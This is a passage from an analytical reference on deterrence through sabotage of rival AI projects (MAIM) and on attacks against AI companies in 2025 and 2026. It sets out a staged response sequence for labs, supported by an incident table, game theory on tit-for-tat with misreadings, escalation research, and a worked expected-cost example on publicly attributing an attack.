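*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, gives the fullest account of how states might misread each other. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so he published this criticism of his own theory. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotage it needlessly. Washington could just as easily miss a real advance, because satellite images can show data centres but not new algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its makers had relied on better methods and needed less hardware.

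Closer spying would help, but the same spies could steal whatever they found, and the other side might treat a bungled operation as hostile.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the AI race. They argue that states would fear a hidden breakthrough even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the proposal at least recommends verification. This is a good reply to the claim that dropping MAIM would remove the danger. It is less convincing as a defence of the simplest form of MAIM, without treaties, because states that have prepared to attack on suspicion will do more harm when their suspicions are wrong.

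Even accurate information might come too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree to draw the line earlier if those projections proved too optimistic, but nobody can settle this from experience. If a lab reported an unexpected jump in its AI's abilities early, its own government might have more time, and perhaps a chance to reassure others before they panic.

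### Sabotage that fails, and computing that spreads out

A company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI at best, because better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one building and may eventually let developers train advanced models without giant data centres. They note that even in wartime, states with strong hackers have rarely carried out severe, well-targeted cyberattacks. Barnett and Scher ask whether a state could keep sabotaging the same project, since the victim may learn from each attack and block the method used.

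Hendrycks and Khoja answer that current AI development is concentrated and vulnerable, and that defending it would take a lot of time and effort and make a state less competitive. They are probably right about the next few years. But a lab that spreads its computing across many sites to survive fires and storms will also weaken MAIM.

There is a deeper problem with the threat itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, compares it with nuclear deterrence. Let V be the value of winning through a nuclear first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of trying. A strike pays only if

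πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, which means V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020 when π is one half, and more than 9,100 when π is one tenth. The threat of terrible retaliation therefore deters very well. In the model's AI race, D drops out of the calculation because a state that waits is just as exposed to a disaster caused by its rival's AI, so fear of catastrophe gives neither side a reason to stop.

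MAIM is meant to penalise only the state that races. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival wrecks it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a government, the project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten. Racing still has an expected gain of 90 (a tenth of 1,000, minus the 10 spent), while giving up gains nothing.

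Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state determined to race. The threats can push it towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. If it refuses all talks, its rivals will know its intentions and can consider "sober next steps". The first two are real benefits, but "sober next steps" sounds like a euphemism for the most severe forms of escalation.

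### The risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would dare to carry out the threat. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would risk nuclear war to prevent American dominance. Washington could also reject MAIM, protect its labs heavily and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share the worry that good defences would leave a state with only violent options. The state might fire a missile at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a dangerous model. They don't reject deterrence, because an uncontrolled race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say which danger is greater.

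Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar comparison to defend their proposal. They say that without cooperation, rational states will escalate anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives them smaller steps. They also say that threatening sabotage could be a proportionate response to a rival's bid for total power, and think that norms will change to permit it.

Current international law gives states little support for sabotaging a rival's AI project. Training a model doesn't normally break an obligation to another state, so it doesn't normally justify countermeasures. It isn't an armed attack either, so it can't justify self-defence. However, a missile strike on the lab might well count as an armed attack and give the lab's government a right to use force. Norms may change, but states that act before they do will find it hard to persuade anyone that their sabotage was a measured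 warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the fear of losing the project deters by itself. But a victim that can't identify the saboteur may still retaliate, perhaps against the wrong country. A lab that names a state on weak evidence makes that mistake more likely.

Rendall and colleagues think a war over AI is unlikely for now, because leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and would be unlikely to attack a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They are less sure what would happen if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to avoid falling permanently behind.

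Two of the RAND critics have since proposed gentler strategies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI development more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance as well as resilience. These strategies suit a company better than MAIM does, because a lab can buy spare equipment and keep a second copy of its weights without anyone's permission, but it has no say in whether its government threatens to sabotage a Chinese data centre.

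### What the 2026 strikes add

Iran, Russia and Ukraine hit data centres in 2026 during wars that had begun for other reasons. Ukraine's drones reportedly disabled Yandex's AI supercomputers, but none of the three countries said it was trying to stop a bid for AI dominance.

The strikes support one part of the theory, that large data centres are easy to find and that fairly cheap weapons can close them for months. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state would attack one in peacetime. Ukraine hit a nuclear power's data centres without provoking a nuclear response, but the two countries had already been at war for years and the strikes changed little, whereas a Chinese strike on a lab in Texas would start a war.

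Iran's threat against the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi looks more like MAIM, because Iran named a particular AI site and set a condition. But the condition was that America should not bomb Iranian power stations, so even a promise by OpenAI never to train another model would not have met it. After Iran's attacks, the Emirati government reportedly planned to disperse the project rather than abandon it. If other governments react in the same way, each physical attack on a data centre will make the next one harder to carry out, which will weaken the threat MAIM relies on.

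## What the cases share, and a response sequence for a company

Here are the incidents by date, with what each company knew about the attacker, what the company and governments did, and what the attacker did next.

| Incident | What the company knew | What it did | What governments did | What the attacker did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 | The trail led to China, without proof against the government | Contained the break-in, warned other victims, blamed China, stopped censoring search | Washington protested quietly; Beijing insisted on its law | Unknown |
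| *Enrica Lexie*, 2012 | A boat was approaching and ignored warnings | Marines aboard shot two men dead | India arrested two marines; Italy went to arbitration | The men were fishermen |
| Sony, 2014 | Very little until the FBI named North Korea | Disconnected its network, called the FBI, cancelled a film and then released it | Attribution, sanctions and, in 2018, a criminal charge | Allegedly robbed a central bank and spread ransomware |
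| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic judged the group Chinese and state-sponsored | Banned accounts, told victims, published | Received information from Anthropic | Unknown |
| Copying of Claude, 2026 | Good evidence against Chinese labs, none of state orders | Banned accounts, accused the labs, made copying harder | The US accused six Chinese firms; China denied it | Opened new accounts, then copied much less, by Anthropic's count |
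| Theft from Mercor, spring 2026 | No public attribution | Reportedly paid a ransom | No action reported | Unclear |
| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Iran said it was responsible | Moved traffic and told customers to leave | They were already at war | Struck again |
| Iran's threats, 2026 | Iran made them openly | Intel protected staff; most companies said little | The UAE reportedly planned to disperse the Stargate site | Did not hit Stargate; made more threats |
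| Posts against data centres, 2026 | OpenAI suspected a contractor for Chinese provinces | Banned accounts and published its doubts | No penalty reported | Unknown |
| Kyiv's data centres, 2026 | Russia was responsible | MiroHost relied on servers abroad | Ukraine struck Yandex | Kept attacking Ukrainian cities |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | An employee was the suspect, with no proof of a state's role | Investigated quietly, called the FBI, fired him | Arrested him and charged him with interception only | The accused man denies the charge |
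| Yandex, 2026 | Ukraine was responsible | Told customers to use other recovery plans | Russia's strikes on Ukraine continued | Hit a Sberbank site |

The most helpful steps didn't require knowing who the attacker was. Sony disconnected its network before it had a suspect, Google warned other victims, and MiroHost had paid for servers abroad before a missile or drone hit its building. None of these steps appears to have worsened a dispute between governments.

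Identifying the attacker rarely ended the attacks. Amazon and Yandex could tell which armed force had hit them, but the strikes continued. North Korea's hackers allegedly moved on to larger crimes after the FBI blamed their government for the attack on Sony. States with a strong reason to attack mostly kept going whether or not the victim spoke up, though outsiders can't count the attacks that states decided against.

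The main exceptions are attackers whom a company or a court could reach. Copying of Claude fell once it became harder and more expensive, and the FBI could arrest the engineer accused of planting the recorder. Protective steps usually do little harm, but the *Enrica Lexie* case is an exception. Marines guarding the ship fired on the wrong people and caused an eight-year dispute between Italy and India.

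### The sequence

A company can decide much of its response before anything happens. The steps below are ordered mainly by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo. The order is this reference's own synthesis of the cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The list leaves out breaking into the attacker's computers, because US law forbids it outside the government programme of August 2026 and a lab has good reasons not to join that programme.

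| Step | Take it when | Who decides | Confidence in attribution | How to reverse it | Step down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect people and contain | Someone may be in danger or an intruder may still have access | The manager on duty | None | Reopen the site, restore accounts | The danger has passed and checks find no intruder |
| 2. Preserve evidence and report in confidence | The event may have been deliberate and serious | Head of security, with a lawyer | None, but give rough odds | Send a correction | The cause proves innocent |
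| 3. Warn others at risk | The same method could hurt them | Head of security | None about the attacker; fair evidence of the method | Update or withdraw the warning | They have closed the weakness |
| 4. Refuse service or sue | Evidence ties an account or person to the abuse | Head of security for bans, chief lawyer for lawsuits | High for the account or person; none for a state | Restore the account, drop the suit | The abuse stops or an appeal succeeds |
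| 5. Name the attacker in public | Naming would do some definite good | Chief executive, after telling the board | Very high, with independent agreement | Publish a retraction, which may not undo the harm | New evidence weakens the finding |
| 6. Reduce exposure or withdraw | Protection no longer makes the risk acceptable | The board | Little, if the danger is clear | Return in stages | The threat has stayed low for an agreed period |
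| 7. Support lawful state action | A government shows its legal authority and needs specific help | The board, on legal advice | High enough for the law the government relies on | Stop helping, though the state may carry on | The aim is met or the state exceeds its authority |

A company doesn't have to take every step. Ship guards may skip their warnings when pirates open fire, and a cloud provider in a war may need to move customers abroad on the first day without naming an attacker. Withdrawal comes sixth because it is hard on staff and customers, even though it needs less evidence than a public accusation. A dispute over copying may never need to go beyond step 4.

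The company should stay at a step until it has a reason to move, such as a new attack, better evidence or a newly discovered victim. Silence from the attacker isn't a reason to move, because the attacker may need time to stop without admitting anything.

The manager on duty needs the authority to clear a building or shut down a cluster at any hour without an executive's approval. A false alarm may waste a day of computing, but that is an acceptable loss when people could be in danger. If nobody is in danger, the team should usually disconnect an affected machine from the network and leave it running, because switching it off erases the evidence in its memory.

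A warning doesn't need to name a suspect, because other operators can act on "Somebody is changing the settings on this type of pump" without knowing who did it. Police may ask the company to keep quiet while they watch an intruder, and OpenAI's quiet handling of the recorder suggests that a short delay can be worth it. The company should refuse if the delay puts anyone's life at risk.

A company can most easily make things worse at step 5. Being certain who was responsible isn't enough reason to say so. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish uncertainty about who did something from deniability, which is the attacker's political room to deny it. Hardly anyone doubted where the soldiers without insignia in Ukraine came from, but Russia could still deny sending them. Deniability can help the victim too. They cite research finding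 that Gulf governments chose face-saving, calming responses to cyberattacks even when confident about who was responsible.

Attributing an attack to a state also affects how people want to respond. Sukin and Hedgecock report an experiment by Leal and Musgrave in which Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack by a state or a terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated individuals. A lab that adds "state-sponsored" to a press release to make a break-in sound less embarrassing may therefore add to the pressure on its government to retaliate.

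Step 7 comes last because the company loses control of what happens next. It covers actions such as testifying in support of sanctions or helping officials take down a server, while giving evidence to the police belongs to step 2. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* urges governments to respond faster, and proportionately, to intrusions that fall short of force. If governments take that advice, companies will get more requests for help at short notice, and they should ask for the legal basis in writing each time.

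### Tit-for-tat when players make mistakes

The sequence relies much more on de-escalation than on punishment. The argument for restraint is that a punishment can hit the wrong party, or look to the other side like a new attack. The argument against it is that an attacker who goes unpunished will come back. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that this worries governments because a victim that backs down may signal that the attacker can act freely as long as it stays below some threshold.

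Game theorists study this choice with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points within a single round, so any reason to cooperate has to come from what the players expect to happen in later rounds.

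The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. It became famous by doing well in computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It rewards cooperation and punishes each defection only once.

Tit-for-tat works badly when players misread each other. Suppose Ana and Ben both play it, and Ana mistakes one of Ben's cooperative moves for a defection. She punishes him in the next round, and he punishes her in the round after, when she has already gone back to cooperating. They keep taking turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave both of them defecting.

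The long-run result is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a player cooperates in one round, and e the chance that the other player misreads the move. The other player will cooperate next time after reading a cooperation correctly or a defection wrongly:

next p = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The chance stops changing when next p equals p, which gives 2ep = e, so p = 1/2. In the long run, two such players therefore cooperate only about half the time if they make any mistakes at all. Rarer mistakes only slow the decline. If the players misread 1 percent of moves, they still cooperate about three quarters of the time after 35 rounds. All four combinations of moves eventually become equally common, so the average score falls from 3 to 2.25.

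The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also answers a defection with cooperation some of the time. Let g be how often it forgives. If g is too low, feuds last a long time, and if it is too high, a selfish player will take advantage. The highest safe value comes from asking whether a single deliberate defection pays:

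1. A player who defects against a cooperating partner gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.
2. The player then goes back to cooperating. The partner punishes with probability 1 − g, and the player gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − g).
3. The partner has now seen a cooperation and cooperates again, so there are no further effects.

A player gains nothing by defecting once if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most one third. A player who always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. That is no better than 3 if g is at most one half, so one third is the stricter limit. The calculation assumes that players care about later rounds as much as the present one and that mistakes are rare.

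With the same 1 percent rate of misreading, two players who each forgive a third of defections cooperate much more often, about 98 percent of the time.

Another forgiving strategy, *tit-for-two-tats*, retaliates only after two defections in a row (*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, 2016). *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) showed mathematically that unforgiving strategies do worse than forgiving ones when players are very patient and seldom make mistakes. But forgiveness has limits. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), a computer study of 26 simple strategies, found that populations were much less likely to end up cooperating when the error rate was higher.

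### Why a company is not a tit-for-tat player

This model suits a company poorly because it depends on copying the other side's last move, and a company can't retaliate in kind. If a foreign intelligence service steals a lab's files, for example, the lab can't lawfully steal the service's files.

The game's payoffs also don't fit these cases. Both players in the game gain from lasting cooperation, but a spy agency may want nothing from a lab except its model, and once it has copied the weights it has no reason to cooperate. Iran's threats depended on what American and Israeli forces did, so the companies couldn't earn good treatment by behaving well. These cases also involve more than two players. The lab's government may retaliate on its behalf without asking, and the attacker may not be able to tell who made that decision.

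So it would be silly for a lab to forgive exactly one attack in three. But a lab that punishes a misread move faces the same danger as a player in the game, since each side then believes that the other started it. Forgiveness is also less risky for a company than for a player. The company can decline to punish a suspected attacker and still change every password, while a player who forgives might get nothing in the next round.

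### Whether cyberattacks escalate

Researchers who have looked for feuds between governments after cyberattacks have found rather few, even though governments retaliate and make mistakes, and the game predicts feuds between players who do both.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used survey experiments to compare public reactions to attacks by different means. People were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, according to *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023). *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reported that many of the about 1,000 participants wouldn't endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an air strike. The researchers thought people often feared a long cyber conflict because the United States depends on the internet more than its adversaries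 do.

But voters don't choose the response, so war games are a useful check. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022), in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, ran one crisis game with more than 500 players over two years. Players gave cyber operations more and more attention, but the operations had little influence on how violent the crises became. Before war began, players mostly used them alongside diplomacy to shape the story. After it began, they used them to support military operations.

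An earlier project combined simulations with a survey of 800 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reported that about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred the escalatory option. Players in the role of China's leaders tended to wait and gather intelligence.

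People may behave differently when the crisis is real. For that, the best evidence is a dataset of cyber incidents between rival states, which Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and their co-authors collected from public sources. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes its second version, which covers 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020:

- Espionage made up 61 percent, simple disruption 28 percent and more serious damage to systems 10.7 percent.
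- On a severity scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means mass death, no incident scored above 6.
- The target made a concession in only 2.8 percent of incidents.

Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded from their earlier work that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them", as Marks reported. One of Marks's examples fits the second claim. The United States knocked a Russian troll farm offline on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, but there was no evidence that this dissuaded Moscow from launching later cyberattacks. Kreps and Schneider were more hopeful about such operations, provided they aimed to disable an adversary's equipment rather than frighten the adversary, which amounts to deterrence by denial carried out by a state.

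The dataset leaves out crimes and most attacks by non-state groups. Secret reprisals would also be missing unless somebody exposed them, so some attacks may have led to retaliation that the researchers couldn't see. The dataset ends in 2020, before AI agents could do most of the work in a break-in.

### Where the reassuring evidence may fail

Cyber operations may have rarely led to escalation so far because they took place in relatively peaceful times. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on relations between the states at the time. During relative peace, which for them means the period since 1991, hacking has given leaders a nonlethal way to relieve tension. In a crisis, the same kind of operation could set off a conflict. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* adds that nobody has experience of cyber operations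 during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. It concludes that academic research gives no basis for confidence that they wouldn't escalate such a crisis. This objection matters to a lab reporting a break-in, because officials could interpret the same incident very differently during a standoff over Taiwan than in a quiet period.

Severity also matters. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) thought that governments would rarely answer a cyber operation with physical force, partly because such operations usually do limited harm. A hack that starts a fire in a data centre might do more. Leal and Musgrave found that the public drew no sharp line between minor and severe attacks. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, support for harsher retaliation rose steadily with how severe people thought the attack was.

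In the newest study, Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether it was an armed attack or a cyberattack, and whether the attackers were Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose a response and its target. The possible responses included doing nothing, imposing sanctions, conducting cyber operations, and using armed force.

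The cadets were more likely to escalate when an attack was more deniable, but they chose milder responses. The first result may come partly from how the researchers defined escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it moved from a hidden method to an open one, or from a proxy to its sponsor. An open armed attack by Iran's army is already at the top of both scales, so a response to it has little or no room to count as escalation. The finding about milder responses doesn't have this problem. The cadets were also future officers reacting to casualties among American soldiers, so they may have been more willing to fight than a president would be over a broken cooling pump.

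The studies suggest that a company is unlikely to start a war by carefully naming the state behind an ordinary hack, which weakens the most dramatic argument for restraint. They weaken the argument for punishment at least as much, because attackers seldom seem to stop when someone retaliates. If punishment is unlikely to work and still carries some risk, a company does better to spend its effort on making the next attack fail. This conclusion applies to the average case, and most of this evidence doesn't cover situations like a lab's data centre burning during an international crisis.

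### A lab that is 70 percent sure

Suppose the cooling in a lab's data centre fails one night and several racks of processors overheat. Engineers get everybody out and find that the pump settings had been changed remotely. After a week, the lab is 70 percent sure that a particular foreign state was responsible. The other possibilities are a criminal, a former contractor and a badly written maintenance script.

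The lab has already cleared the building, secured the pumps, saved the logs and warned other operators with the same equipment. It still has to choose between leaving the matter at a confidential report to its government and also naming the state in public. The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units, and include harm to people outside the company:

| | The state did it | The state did not do it |
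|---|---|---|
| Confidential report only | 30 | 2 |
| Public naming | 20 | 100 |

If the suspected state was responsible, naming it publicly is somewhat better than reporting it confidentially, because publicity may make the attacker more careful, though the state may also retaliate against the lab's staff or business. If the state was not responsible, a confidential report does little harm, while a false public accusation may damage relations between two governments and expose the lab to a lawsuit.

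Let p be the chance that the state did it. The expected costs are:

- Confidential report: 30p + 2(1 − p)
- Public naming: 20p + 100(1 − p)

At 70 percent, the report costs 21.6 and naming costs 44, so the lab should keep to the report. The two costs are equal when 10p = 98(1 − p), which gives p = 98/108, or about 91 percent. Naming costs less only above that level.

The exact figure matters less than the factors that change it. At 70 percent confidence, naming would be better only if the benefit of naming correctly were more than 42 units instead of 10. Alerting other operators to an urgent danger could bring that much benefit, but the lab has already warned them without naming anyone.

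Waiting also has some value, because the lab can follow a confidential report with a public statement but can't easily retract a public statement. Suppose another month of investigation will leave the lab either 95 percent or 20 percent sure. If 70 percent is a fair estimate now, the chance of reaching 95 percent is two-thirds. The lab would then name the state, with an expected loss of 24. At 20 percent, it would make only the confidential report, with an expected loss of 7.6. The average is about 18.5, so waiting is better than deciding today unless the delay itself adds a loss of more than about 3 units.

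Public opinion makes an early accusation more dangerous. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to imagined cyberattacks and varied how certain the government was about the culprit. Support for retaliation emerged at about 60 percent certainty, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), though people gave allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals. If the public treated the lab's estimate like the government's, "70 percent sure it was China" would be enough for many voters to want retaliation, despite a 30 percent chance, by the lab's own estimate, that the accusation was wrong.

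The lab may also be tempted to count only the harm to itself. Suppose that 85 of the 100 units of harm in the worst case fall on other people, such as citizens of the two countries and foreign staff who come under suspicion. If the lab counts only the remaining 15, going public looks like the better choice once it is about 57 percent sure, so a lab that is 70 percent sure will go public. A careful company can therefore calculate correctly and still speak too soon, which is why step 5 requires a government or a second investigator to reach the same conclusion independently.
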